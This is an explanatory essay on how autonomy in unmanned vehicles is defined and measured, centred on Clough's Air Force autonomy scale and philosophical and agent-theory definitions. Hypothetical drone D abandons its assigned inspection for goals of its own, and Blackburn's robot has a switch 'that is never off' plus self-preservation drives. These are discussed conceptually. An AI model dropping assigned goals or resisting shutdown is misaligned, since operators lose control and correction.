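# Autonomy and intelligence in unmanned vehicles: what autonomy means and how to measure it

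## Who decides what an unmanned vehicle does

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle, ship or submarine with no crew aboard. Navies use them to look for mines, border agencies fly them on patrol, and companies use small unmanned aircraft, commonly called drones, to carry parcels or inspect equipment. People often call an unmanned vehicle autonomous when it can pursue a mission without an operator watching over it. Around 2000 the US Air Force needed a way to measure the autonomy of its own aircraft. Any such measure has to start from who, or what, makes the decisions during a mission, and the lack of a crew aboard is not enough to determine that.

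The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), defined an unmanned system as a powered physical system with no human operator aboard, which acts in the physical world to accomplish assigned tasks. This definition doesn't specify who steers. The European Union's legal definition, reproduced by the aviation safety site SKYbrary in *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, covers both aircraft that operate autonomously and aircraft that a pilot flies remotely. When Cummings, Bruni and colleagues surveyed the field in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), the Predator, an unmanned military aircraft, still needed a crew of two on the ground.

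NIST's framework defines four modes of operation. In remote control, a person steers continuously while watching the vehicle directly. In teleoperation, the person steers using data from the vehicle's sensors or gives it one small goal after another. A semi-autonomous vehicle works alone between exchanges with a person, and the two may share the planning. A fully autonomous vehicle completes its assigned mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention and adapts to conditions as it does so. One vehicle can use several of these modes in a single flight.

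Here, "operator" means the person responsible for the vehicle during a mission, who may steer it, approve its plans, watch it or only assign the goal. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, uses "drone operator" differently, for whoever owns or rents the drone, which may be a company, and calls the person who flies it the "remote pilot" (*What are the applicability dates under EU regulation 2019/947 and 2019/945?*).

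US regulators are now moving commercial drone operators from steering toward issuing high-level commands. Under current rules, most commercial drones must stay within sight of a pilot or of observers on the ground unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The think tank CSIS, in *Beyond Line of Sight*, points out that this requirement is poorly suited to inspections that stretch for dozens of miles. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make flights beyond sight routine. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), "flight coordinators" would issue these commands through automated systems, and industry groups complained that this effectively rules out hands-on piloting. Companies would still have to record which staff they assigned to each flight, according to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*. The final rule was still under federal review on December 3, 2026, four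 days before its legal deadline, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### The control loop

Whoever controls it, a moving vehicle depends on a repeating cycle that engineers call a control loop. Something senses the surroundings, something interprets the sensor data, something decides what to do, and the vehicle acts, which changes the surroundings and starts the cycle again. The military version is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). The US Air Force pilot John Boyd devised it to explain why the quicker and more accurate decision-maker wins a dogfight, and the Air Force later based an autonomy scale on it.

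Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "the Loop"*, explain the cycle using a robot, Hal, that meets a boulder while traveling down a road. Hal must sense both the boulder and the ground on either side, because it cannot find a way past if it sees only the rock. Interpreting means combining many separate readings into a usable picture, for example that the boulder is too heavy to push but the ground to the left is open. If Hal's processor is slow, the robot has to stop while it works this out, or it hits the boulder. Deciding means listing the possible moves and weighing them for safety, speed and efficiency. The robot's body limits how it can act; a wheeled rover, for example, cannot jump. Errors carry forward through the cycle, so a bad reading during sensing leaves Hal with fewer options when it acts.

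The four steps overlap in real machines, and Marra and McNeil concede that the scheme simplifies. It is useful here because either a person or a machine can do each step, whoever does the others. With a remotely steered robot, the machine collects the pictures and turns the wheels, while the person interprets and decides. With the same sensors and the same boulder ahead, Hal could also stop and call for help, work out a way round and ask permission, go round unless the operator vetoes the move, or go round without asking anybody.

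Suppose a robot called Hal is programmed to turn left ninety degrees, advance five feet and turn right whenever something blocks the road. Hal's programmers chose this path in advance, though a bystander might think Hal was choosing it. A machine that carries out choices people made in advance is automatic. Marra and McNeil note that enough layers of automation can start to look like something else, which is one reason that watching a vehicle from outside is a poor way to find out who decides.

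### Inner loops and outer loops

A vehicle runs several control loops at once. The inner loop keeps it stable, which in an aircraft means correcting for gusts many times during a single turn. The outer loop determines where the vehicle goes and why. Cummings and colleagues describe three nested loops, with motion control innermost, then navigation (routes, arrival times and areas to avoid), then mission management. A further loop checks the health of the vehicle's systems from time to time.

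The order of the loops matters because a failure in an inner loop disrupts the loops outside it. If neither a person nor software is keeping the aircraft level, a good route doesn't help. A person who has to fly by hand therefore spends most of their attention on the inner loop and has little left for the mission. Cummings and colleagues attributed many Predator crashes to operators who focused on the wrong loop at the wrong moment. They argued that one person could manage several aircraft only if software took over motion control and routine navigation. They left the outermost loop to people because it requires judgment and abstract reasoning, which software generally could not supply in 2007. The boundary between the loops that people control and those that software controls is not fixed.

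Knowing that software flies an aircraft therefore tells us little about who decides what the aircraft does. *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (National Research Council, 2005) reproduces a scale from the X-45 program, which built prototype unmanned combat aircraft. At the scale's lowest level, "manual operation", the human directs every mission function, but the vehicle "still flies autonomously". According to *Rapid Verification and Validation of Strategic Autonomous Algorithms Using Human-in-the-Loop Architectures* (Lum, Rowland and colleagues, 2009), most mission algorithms assume that an inner loop already keeps the vehicle stable.

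The loops also run at different speeds. *Autonomous Systems* (Watson and Scheidt, 2005) describes a three-layer design that had by then become almost universal in vehicles from submersibles to spacecraft. The bottom layer reacts within seconds, for instance to a new object nearby. The middle layer works in minutes, following the plan step by step and switching to a backup plan if someone has already prepared one. The top layer works in hours and builds new plans.

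The top layer runs separately because planning can be slow. A planner usually searches a vast number of possible action sequences for the best one, and the general form of that search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. An aircraft cannot wait for such a search to finish before it levels its wings. While the planner works, the faster layers keep following the old plan, or at least keep the vehicle safe, until a new one is ready. Watson and Scheidt's example is a spacecraft that is partway through photographing one object when its sensors detect a more interesting one. It has to drop its plan and build another while staying stable.

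### From mission goal to movements

The outer loop needs a mission goal, which is the result the vehicle's operator wants from the mission. NIST's vocabulary defines a goal as a result to achieve or maintain and a task as a named activity that a person or machine performs to get there. It calls the lowest-level task a skill. The National Research Council likewise describes a mission as a hierarchy, in which planners break phases such as launch, operations and recovery into smaller activities, and those into primitive ones.

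A company might send four drones to photograph a 40 km pipeline. The mission goal is a complete set of usable pictures. Its subgoals are to reach the pipeline, cover each section and bring the images back. Each subgoal breaks down into tasks, such as flying to the next waypoint (a location the drone must pass through, within some tolerance), holding a set height above the pipe, and aiming the camera. Each task breaks down into movements, which are the climbs, turns and changes of speed that the inner loop carries out. This ordering is called the goal hierarchy. Each item in it is the reason for any items below it and can usually be achieved in more than one way.

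Because a goal can be achieved in more than one way, a vehicle can change its tasks and movements without changing its mission goal. A drone photographing a pipeline does this when it flies around an obstacle and rejoins the pipeline. If it skips a section, it gives up a subgoal and leaves a gap in the pictures. If it turns for home early, it gives up the mission goal, at least for that flight. Who decides can therefore differ from one level of the hierarchy to the next. An operator may leave every movement to the software, approve changes to tasks, and keep sole control of the mission goal.

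### Four drones and a blocked route

Now suppose there are fires in the area, and any of the four drones may find smoke across its route. Nobody knew where the smoke would drift when the company planned the mission. Engineers use "uncertainty" to mean unforeseen conditions like this, in the surroundings or in the vehicle itself. All four drones keep themselves level and on course without help, but they differ in who makes the larger decisions, such as what to do about the smoke.

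| Drone | What it does when smoke blocks the route | Who chooses the response | Who sets the mission goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turns back | The people who programmed it, before takeoff | The operator |
| B | Plans a detour and waits for approval | The software proposes, the operator approves | The operator |
| C | Plans a detour and takes it | The software, in flight | The operator |
| D | Does what C does, or drops the inspection for a purpose of its own | The software, in flight | The operator at first, then possibly the drone |

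Drone A flies fixed waypoints. It senses the smoke and responds, but it follows a rule that somebody wrote earlier, so A is automatic in the same way as the Hal that always turns left. It has Watson and Scheidt's bottom and middle layers but no planner. On a clear day, A would photograph the whole pipeline without input from the operator, and its flight would look just like C's. Their flights would differ only when something happened that the plan didn't cover.

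Drone B's planner proposes actions, and a person must approve them before the drone carries them out. Cummings and colleagues call this arrangement management by consent. The operator can catch a bad route before the drone flies it, but must always be available. With several drones in the air, requests can pile up faster than one person can judge them, and B's battery runs down while it waits. If a hill cuts the radio link, B can't get permission to fly a detour even if its planner has found a good one. B's planner is not necessarily worse than C's. The two drones could run identical code, with a single setting that makes B wait for approval.

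Drone C follows a division of labor that Bamberger (2006) describes in work on unmanned vehicles at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The operator supplies goals, constraints and resources, and the vehicles choose how to carry out the mission. C's goal is to take the photographs, and its constraints might be places to avoid and a minimum battery reserve.

Even so, the company has to decide how much risk C may take in its choices. Marra and McNeil imagine that Hal normally considers only moves with a 90% chance of success, but the only way past the boulder is a jump with an 80% chance. A cautious Hal stops, while a more assertive one lowers its own threshold and jumps. C could face the same choice at the edge of the smoke, and permission to lower its threshold is separate from permission to change its route.

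Drone D can do everything C can. It may also stop inspecting the pipeline and do something else, for a reason that came neither from the operator nor from its designers. For example, it might spend the rest of its battery photographing birds. A drone that wanders off because its navigation has failed is different, because it has not adopted a new goal. D is hypothetical, but Marra and McNeil write that most assertive machines would alter only the means to ends that humans set, while one approaching "true autonomy" might have authority to alter the ends as well. D's extra power is to change the goal at the top of its hierarchy, which makes it no better than C at finding a way round smoke.

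Which of the four is autonomous, and which is the most autonomous, depends on three questions that the word leaves open. One is whether a vehicle must set its own goals. C pursues a goal that the operator assigned, while D can pursue one it set itself, and it is not obvious which of them "autonomous" should describe.

Definitions of autonomy also differ on what counts as being without oversight. Vehicle A receives nothing from its operator while in the air, but vehicle C's operator may watch a screen the whole time, ready to press a stop button. EU drone law (EUR-Lex, 2025) reserves "autonomous operation" for flights in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene, so a working stop button would disqualify C. NIST's definition of "autonomous", however, allows further interaction with people along the way.

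The most intelligent drone is not necessarily the most autonomous. Even if B had by far the best planner of the four and found safe routes that C and D would miss, it would still hover at the edge of the smoke until somebody answered.

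## The Air Force argument that autonomy is not intelligence

In *Metrics, Schmetrics! How The Heck Do You Determine A UAVs Autonomy Anyway?* (2002), Bruce Clough argued that the US Air Force should measure the autonomy of its unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), not their intelligence. Clough led a technical area at the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio, and he wrote the paper for a NIST workshop on metrics for intelligent systems. The argument takes up less than a page, and most of the rest of the paper describes the autonomy scale that his group built.

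### Who asked for a measure

Clough's group was developing software to control unmanned aircraft, and people kept asking how autonomous the aircraft were and how anyone could tell. Clough writes that the group usually brushed the question off. Less than a year before the paper, it was ordered to produce national metrics for autonomy.

The order was connected with the Fixed-Wing Vehicle Initiative, through which the Department of Defense was coordinating aircraft research across the armed services and industry. Clough describes the goal as technology that would let unmanned aircraft replace piloted ones on any conceivable mission. The initiative needed metrics so that its managers could tell when they had reached a goal. The group decided that a metric had to be simple enough for senior managers to understand from a couple of briefing slides. It also had to cover past, present and future aircraft,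 in steps fine enough to show each research program's achievements. These requirements serve people who plan budgets, and none concerns whether a given aircraft completes a given mission.

The group spent a month looking for an existing measure of autonomy, with help from the laboratory's librarians, and found two. One, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, rated how well simple robots could survive in the world. The other came from Draper Laboratory, which builds robots for military and other federal customers. Clough remarks that a search for measures of machine intelligence would have turned up an overwhelming number of papers. In a note, he concedes that they missed Thomas Sheridan's scale of how much a computer decides for its operator because they searched for "autonomy" instead of "teleoperation".

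### Automatic and autonomous

Clough complains that news and trade articles use "automatic" and "autonomous" as if they meant the same thing. In his usage, an automatic system follows its programming exactly and has no choice, while an autonomous system makes choices free of outside influence. An autopilot is automatic because it stays on a course that somebody else chose, whereas an autonomous guidance system chooses its own course and then stays on it. Clough classes a cruise missile as automatic because people make all its choices before launch.

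The missile flies with nobody aboard or at the controls, which is what many people picture when they hear "autonomous", but it is automatic. Drone A is also automatic, because it follows fixed waypoints.

The examples support the distinction better than its wording does. Every computer program does what it was programmed to do, including the one that picks a course for the autonomous guidance system, which would normally pick the same course again given the same sensor readings. An autopilot also has some options, since it corrects for each gust in ways that nobody scheduled. The two machines differ in when the course is chosen. Someone sets the autopilot's course beforehand, whereas the guidance system works one out in flight from information that its programmers did not have. Clough uses this test to class the missile, and it does not require free will. Engineers have to apply it separately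 at each level of the goal hierarchy.

Thomas Whalen had proposed another definition two years earlier, while on the advisory board of a NIST workshop held in 2000. The board's letters survive as *The Preliminary Discussions*. He considered a machine autonomous if circumstances are likely to arise in which nobody can predict what it will do. The machine need not behave randomly, because complexity is enough to make it unpredictable. This definition handles the autopilot and the guidance system well, but it is too broad. Whalen himself observes that no one person will ever know all of a program as large as Windows, yet few people would call an operating system autonomous because it sometimes surprises them.

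*Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a more basic objection from philosophers. In the strict philosophical sense, an autonomous being prescribes the rules that govern its own actions, while an automaton follows rules that someone programmed into it. By that standard Clough's guidance system is an automaton too, and engineers who call it autonomous have blurred the boundary he wanted to sharpen. The paper goes on to treat that boundary as fluid. This isn't a problem for an engineer deciding whether an aircraft needs an onboard planner, because when the choice is made is still a matter of fact.

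Military writers have tended to draw the line between automation and autonomy where Clough's examples do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, compared automation to a washing machine. The machine can run a set series of tasks, but it cannot sense an unbalanced load, stop and rebalance itself. Penney said an autonomous machine can adapt and take unplanned action within the limits of its programming. Her definition therefore does not require the machine to be free of outside influence.

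### The bacteria and the three-year-old

Clough's main target was the 2000 workshop, whose whole tone, he wrote, was that "intelligence is autonomy". He replied that many stupid things are quite autonomous, such as bacteria, and that many very smart things are not, such as his three-year-old daughter, "seemingly most of the time". He then defined intelligence, while admitting that there are a myriad of definitions, as the capability of discovering knowledge and using it to do something. For autonomy he gave two definitions. One, from the engineer Lawrence Fogel, is the ability to generate one's own purposes without any instruction from outside, and the other, his own, is having free will. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

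1. Some autonomous things are not intelligent, and some intelligent things are not autonomous.
2. So autonomy and intelligence are different properties.
3. The Air Force wants to know how well an unmanned aircraft will do a task, or better still work out tasks that reach a goal, when nobody is around to do it for the aircraft.
4. It does not care how intelligent the aircraft is, as long as the aircraft does the job.
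5. So measures of intelligence are of little use to the Air Force.

The first two steps hold up if one accepts the examples, but there is a problem at step 5. Two different properties can still be correlated closely enough for one to be a good guide to the other. Height is not weight, since there are short, heavy people and tall, light people, but knowing a stranger's height helps in guessing their weight. To reach his conclusion, Clough needs a further premise, that among unmanned aircraft intelligence is a poor guide to how well the job gets done, and bacteria and small children are no evidence for that.

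Whalen argued in his letters that the premise is false, at least for some missions. If designers can specify all of a machine's behavior in advance, he wrote, the intelligence and the autonomy belong to the design team, and the delivered machine needs neither. If they can't, the machine needs intelligence before anyone can trust it. Without intelligence, it needs an operator to monitor it, so it isn't autonomous. The pipeline drones fit this argument well. On a clear day, drone A gets by with no intelligence of its own. When smoke drifts across the route, a drone has to find out where the smoke is and use that information to plan a detour if it is to finish the job unattended, and doing so is intelligence by Clough's own definition.

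In criticizing the Draper scheme, Clough replies that many successful autonomous systems, including insects, work by pure reaction. Planning, he says, is not a prerequisite for autonomy and "just allows better reactions to complicated situations". But an aircraft that could replace pilots on any conceivable mission would face many complicated situations. He also objects that the Draper scheme rates situational awareness by the number of sensors and how they are combined, when it should rate whether the system understands what is going on around it. The ACL chart, the scale his group finished, gives higher marks to aircraft that can infer an enemy's tactics. His measure of autonomy therefore again includes intelligence, as he defined it, under other names.

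A narrower version of step 5 is much more plausible. The one intelligence test Clough names is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. The Air Force would learn next to nothing from a good score about whether an aircraft could find its way around a missile site. The workshop's organizers describe a similar problem in *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy* (2000), the NIST white paper that Clough cites. Their example is a very clever climate controller that adjusts the humidity and looks for patterns in the user's commands, when the user only wants a steady temperature. A simple thermostat does better, and the user asks what the merit of intelligence is "if the job has not been done".

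Clough somewhat overstates the opposition. The white paper calls "constructed systems with autonomy" intelligent systems, but it labels this a metaphor and says that different degrees of autonomy require different degrees of intelligence. The advisory board also disagreed on the matter. John Laird, in *The Preliminary Discussions*, thought that autonomy was probably a separate dimension, related to how general a system's intelligence is. Marwan Jabri found the difference between intelligent and autonomous systems very vague.

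Paul Davis, another member of the board, made a point that bears directly on step 4. He wanted to measure intelligence as well as performance. He suggested that two machines might perform equally well only because the testers' set of tasks was too limited to reveal the difference between them. The Air Force could not test every conceivable mission, so it would need something besides past results to judge how a machine would do on the untested ones. A good measure of intelligence, if anyone had one, would be an obvious candidate.

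### Free will and the assigned job

A separate problem is that the definitions of autonomy do not fit what Clough sets out to measure. He writes that all the Air Force cares about is that the aircraft "does the job assigned", but an aircraft that generated its own purposes might refuse the job. Of the four drones, only Drone D comes close to meeting either definition, and nobody would buy it to replace a pilot because it can abandon the pipeline to photograph birds.

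Clough's own examples also fit the definitions badly. A three-year-old has many purposes that nobody gave her, so she is very autonomous by Fogel's definition, even though she cannot manage without someone looking after her. Bacteria do meet Fogel's definition, at least on the view in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) that organisms from simple cells upward are inherently autonomous because nobody programs them or supplies their goals. But it is hard to see free will in bacteria. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) grants that single-celled organisms regulate themselves, but finds that their reactions to things like light seem to depend entirely on the kind of organism they are, and not on what each one has learned.

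Both examples work if "autonomous" means able to carry on unattended, which is close to what the Air Force wanted. *Towards Intelligent Active Particles* (2025) offers a machine parallel in microscopic particles that researchers can steer so that they sense their surroundings, react to them and learn from experience. The particles depend on an external computer for the learning, so they are less autonomous than bacteria, however "smart" their behavior.

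The mismatch is clearest in Clough's first note. Before anyone asked for national metrics, his laboratory had sorted unmanned aircraft into four categories by how much people intervened and where.

| Category | What the aircraft does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | Flies as directed | Makes all the decisions |
| Remotely operated | Does the piloting and asks permission to do tasks | Decides where it goes and what it does there |
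| Remotely supervised | Carries out its own tasks | Takes command only if the aircraft fails to carry them out properly |
| Fully autonomous | Translates goals into tasks and does them, with authority over all decisions | Supplies the goals |

A fully autonomous aircraft therefore gets its goals from people. By Fogel's definition it is not autonomous, and its "authority to make all decisions" can only cover decisions about how to reach those goals. Drone B is a remotely operated aircraft, which Clough nicknames a "mother-may-I" system. Drone C is fully autonomous, but the same drone with the same software is remotely supervised if its operator is standing by to take over. Drone D sets its own goals, which none of the four categories allows for.

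The cruise missile doesn't fit the categories either. Nobody commands it in flight, so it would be at the top of a list ordered by human involvement, but it doesn't translate goals into tasks, because its planners did that before launch. The categories describe how much people intervene and leave out the distinction Clough draws in the body of the paper between automatic and autonomous.

In the abstract, Clough describes the assignment as an order to develop "intelligent autonomous UAV control metrics" and calls the result "an IQ test for the flyborgs, if you will". The paper's keywords include machine intelligence metrics, and one of the two sources for the new scale was Draper's "3D Intelligence Space". The IQ test is probably a joke, since one of his headings reads "We Need To Measure Autonomy, Not Intelligence", but even he had trouble keeping the two terms separate.

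The most charitable way to read Clough is to ignore both definitions of autonomy and keep the statement of what the Air Force wanted. Autonomy then means the ability to do an assigned job unattended, including turning a goal into tasks. The note and the body of the paper then agree, the missile is rightly excluded, and the bacteria and the daughter illustrate the right point. This meaning also suits the purpose of the program. Clough's colleague Bob Smith had pointed out that the group was designing software to replace pilots' decisions, and suggested measuring it the way researchers measure pilots. Pilots do not choose the war, or usually the target, but they have a good deal of latitude in carrying out a mission, and "free will" may have been Clough's loose name for that latitude.

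Two difficulties remain. Intelligence might still help predict who, or what, will do the job well. And Clough began by asking how well an aircraft would do a task, but the ACL chart lists the abilities an aircraft has at each level. A laboratory could place an aircraft on the chart without finding out how often it succeeds.

### What later authors kept

Free will has mostly dropped out of the literature. In a 2014 article on autonomous aircraft for Air Force Magazine (now Air & Space Forces Magazine), Rebecca Grant quoted the top category from Clough's note, in which the system receives its goals from humans, as his laboratory's definition of a fully autonomous system. She also reported that in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, complained that people in the field often used "autonomy" incorrectly for automated operations. Clough had made the same complaint about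 the trade press ten years earlier.

The same idea appears in NIST's vocabulary, in which a fully autonomous vehicle completes an assigned mission. Clough contributed to the terminology document by Bruemmer, Ferlis and colleagues, and his colleague Robert Smith sat on its authoring committee. Outside aviation, *New Software Metrics for Evaluation and Comparison of Advanced Power Management Systems* (2016) credits Clough's work on measurement and treats autonomy as the ability to make decisions and perform a mission with minimal human intervention. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) and *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reproduce the levels of his scale but do not discuss the argument about intelligence.

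Frost, Goebel and Celaya, of NASA's Ames Research Center, took that argument further than Clough had in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*. Clough wrote that intelligence measures "tell us little". They say that nobody can use the "so called intelligence" of an autonomous system to predict whether it will attain its goals. They offer no evidence for this claim, but set the Turing test aside because of it. They quote a definition from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics under which an autonomous aircraft achieves its goal "as assigned by human operators".

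Young (2007), also at Ames, had already proposed an intelligence test, called a UAV Turing test, that is hard to reconcile with the unqualified claim that intelligence measures are useless. Its measures include an autonomous system's average success over a set of simulated missions, a human operator's average success on the same missions, and reviewers' ratings of the "intelligence" guiding the vehicle. The Air Force could learn a good deal from such scores about how well an aircraft does its job, so whether intelligence measures are useless depends on what their designers choose to count.

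Recent work still cites the distinction but doesn't always keep to it. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) open *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* by citing Clough for the point that autonomy and intelligence are essentially different, and they repeat Fogel's definition. A paragraph later they write that control engineers generally want an autonomous system, rather than an intelligent one, that can fulfill a set of predefined missions, which is close to the opposite of generating one's own purposes. They then say they will use the two words interchangeably, as the rest of the literature does. Their reason is that high autonomy and low intelligence are hard to tell apart in practice, and that the highest level of autonomy they describe for a single aircraft, which includes replanning its own route and compensating for most faults, requires learning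 throughout the control system, from keeping the aircraft level to planning its path.

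## Self-set goals or assigned goals

Lawrence Fogel defined autonomy as the ability to generate one's own purposes without any instruction from outside. This conflicts with most aerospace usage, in which people supply the purpose and a vehicle is autonomous if it can achieve that purpose by itself. Engineers who cite Fogel and then design aircraft for predefined missions, as Emami and colleagues do, use both definitions.

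### A robot that governs itself

The history of the word supports Fogel. "Autonomy" combines the Greek words for "self" and "law", and Greek writers applied it to cities that made their own laws. In 1785, Immanuel Kant applied it to the will, which he called autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on. He counted appetites as outside influences, so someone who acts only from hunger is not autonomous in his sense.

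Fogel gave no argument for his definition. It comes before several dictionary definitions in the glossary entry for "autonomy" in NIST's 2000 white paper. The narrowest of these dictionary definitions is self-government in local or internal affairs. A province with that kind of autonomy runs its own schools while the national government conducts foreign policy. An aircraft that plans its own route to an assigned target is autonomous in this local sense but not in Fogel's.

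Michael Blackburn, of the US Navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Center in San Diego, tried to work out what a robot would need in order to govern itself. Blackburn (2002), in *Autonomy and Intelligence*, begins by asking why the Earth doesn't qualify, since it travels around the sun without help. His answer is that the Earth would do nothing about an asteroid in its path. A laboratory robot with sonar can steer away from obstacles, and many developers call this autonomous behavior. But the robot has an on-off switch. If somebody turns it off, or the battery runs down, the robot can no longer avoid anything. Blackburn therefore treats autonomy as something a machine can lose from one moment to the next, and lists six mechanisms that it needs to stay autonomous:

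- an on-off switch that is never off
- sensors that monitor its energy reserves
- the mobility to get more energy
- sensors that detect hazards in advance
- the mobility to protect itself from those hazards
- decision elements that connect what it senses to what it does

Blackburn argues that all animals are autonomous because they have all six. Living animals differ in intelligence but not in autonomy.

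A robot has to move to collect energy, but moving uses energy, and the way to a power source may run past a hazard. So the robot has to keep deciding when, where and how far to move. Blackburn calls the internal state behind these decisions hunger. As the sensed energy reserve falls, hunger drives the robot more strongly toward a power source. Hazard sensors similarly drive it away from danger, and the decision elements weigh the two influences against each other.

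Blackburn also thought that robots needed hunger to learn. Developers often train a robot by flipping a switch to signal approval when it does what they want. He doubted that this was a reward, because the robot was indifferent to the outcome. To reward it properly, developers would first have to deprive it of something, such as energy, until its own sensors drove it to search. His claim about what learning requires has not held up. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behavior to increase a score that its developers define, and developers have trained capable robots this way without depriving them of power. Blackburn could reply that a score is not a true reward, but these robots learned anyway, so learning would not require a true reward.

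Blackburn's most important requirement is that the criteria for an autonomous robot's behavior be intrinsic to it, not imposed from outside. A robot that only obeys orders is therefore not autonomous, however capable it is. This is a problem for anyone who wants an autonomous robot to do work for them. Blackburn suggests that an owner might temporarily suspend the autonomy mechanisms, have the robot do something useful and then release it undamaged, though he calls the feasibility of this speculative. The suggestion also fits poorly with his list, which includes a switch that is never off, because the owner could suspend the robot at will.

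A household robot vacuum comes close to having all six mechanisms. It monitors its battery, returns to its dock to recharge, and detects stairs and backs away from them. It falls short mainly because its owner can turn it off. If the manufacturer removed the switch, the vacuum would have all six mechanisms but would still do little except clean floors on its owner's schedule, so the mechanisms alone do not give a machine goals of its own.

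### Motives that generate goals

In the 1990s, computer scientists who studied agents, meaning roughly programs or machines that act in pursuit of goals, were also trying to define autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, wrote their definitions in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. Without the notation, they amount to this:

- An object has a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of.
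- An agent is an object with a set of goals, and that set is not empty.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with a set of motivations, and that set is not empty.

A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and an agent can have one without knowing it. A coffee cup is an object when nobody is using it, but when someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing the coffee. A robot that rivets panels onto a hull is also an agent, even if its goal is only implicit in its design.

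Agents can get their goals from other agents, which may in turn have got them from others. This chain has to start somewhere, and Luck and d'Inverno start it with agents that generate their own goals. They define autonomy as this ability. The goals come from motivations, which are desires or preferences. Greed, for example, doesn't specify a state of the world to achieve, but it can lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

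Their main example is a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, which they define as fixing tyres onto cars on a production line; hunger, which means keeping its power up; and self-preservation, which means avoiding breakdowns. Normally the robot generates the goal of attaching tyres. If its power runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing.

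Hunger and self-preservation resemble Blackburn's drives, but achievement is harder to accept as a purpose of the robot's own. The factory needs tyres on its cars, and the robot has a built-in drive to put them there. It is hard to see how this differs from an order given in advance and built into the design. Luck and d'Inverno say that motivations are "non-derivative", meaning that they do not come from any further goal, but their formal definition only requires the robot to have at least one. A designer could therefore make any agent count as autonomous by relabelling an assigned goal as a motivation.

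A later short paper by Luck and d'Inverno, in *Autonomy*, distinguishes a strong view of autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals, which an agent either has or lacks, from a weak view of autonomy as independence, which comes in degrees. They think autonomy differs from independence because an autonomous agent can depend on somebody else for a particular goal without losing its autonomy. They still accept independence as a practical approximation of autonomy.

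Under the strong view, an autonomous agent can still take orders. Luck and d'Inverno link this view to the work of Cristiano Castelfranchi and describe an autonomous agent as one that can generate goals, choose among them and adopt other agents' goals to further its own ends. By this definition, an employee who follows a manager's instructions in return for a salary is autonomous.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, calls autonomy a relational concept, so anyone who calls an agent autonomous needs to say what it is autonomous from. He treats autonomy from the environment separately from autonomy from other agents. He also distinguishes executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent pursues a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns whose goal it is. Drone C has a good deal of executive autonomy but no motivational autonomy. The Air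 Force wanted executive autonomy, while Clough's quotation from Fogel describes motivational autonomy.

Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, disagree with Fogel for a different reason. They think the origin of a goal doesn't matter. Most people would call a dog autonomous but not a chess computer. Unpredictability can't explain this difference, they argue, because both are deterministic on the standard scientific view. In their view, the chess computer lacks the right kind of goals.

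They define a goal as a pair, G = (s, F), where s is the system's current state and F is the set of final states it is trying to reach. The state s must lie outside F, because otherwise the goal would already be met. For a pipeline drone, s might be the drone at the depot with no pictures, and F would contain every state in which it is back at the depot with a complete set.

Covrigaru and Lindsay then ask whether a machine can have truly new goals. It can adopt a goal from outside or create a subgoal while pursuing an existing one. In both cases, they argue, the machine's initial structure determines in one way or another every goal it will ever have. The Unix operating system acquires a goal whenever a user starts a program, yet few people would call it autonomous. Covrigaru and Lindsay also don't think that generating goals at random, without outside instruction, would make a machine autonomous.

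One definition of autonomy requires that a system have several top-level goals to choose among. A person who chooses between watching television at home and going to the movies makes an autonomous decision, even if neither idea is new. A chess computer can't make such a choice because it can only play chess. Choosing among subgoals doesn't count, since any problem-solving program does that.

Covrigaru and Lindsay add that some of the goals should be homeostatic, meaning that the system must keep a condition true rather than achieve it once. A child who washes the dishes in the sink has finished the job, but a maid who must keep clean dishes in the cabinet has to start again whenever they run out. They concede that such goals do not strictly fit their formal definition, because the maid may begin with a full cabinet, which puts s inside F, and still have the goal of keeping it full.

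By this standard, an operator can make a drone more autonomous by assigning it more goals. Drone C is much like the chess computer when its only task is to photograph one pipeline. If the operator instead assigns four pipelines in any order and tells C to always keep its battery above 20%, C has several top-level goals, one of them homeostatic, and has to choose what to do next. Fogel's definition would still exclude C, because the operator set all of those goals.

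### Who installed the hunger

The phrase "without any instruction from outside" is hard to apply to any machine. Blackburn's robot would be hungry because an engineer had connected a charge sensor to its motors. That connection seems to be an instruction from outside, even if the engineer gave it only once.

Blackburn reasonably replies that animals didn't choose their hunger either. Evolution installed it, and we still consider foxes autonomous. But if a drive installed by an engineer can count as a robot's own, so could a drive to photograph pipelines installed by a company. A drone with that drive would fly out every morning and behave exactly like a drone doing an assigned job.

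Who benefits from a drive is a poor guide to whose drive it is. Hunger serves the robot and photography serves the company, but that is weak evidence that only the hunger is the robot's own. Breeders strengthened the sheepdog's urge to herd for the benefit of farmers, yet the urge is as much a part of the dog as its appetite.

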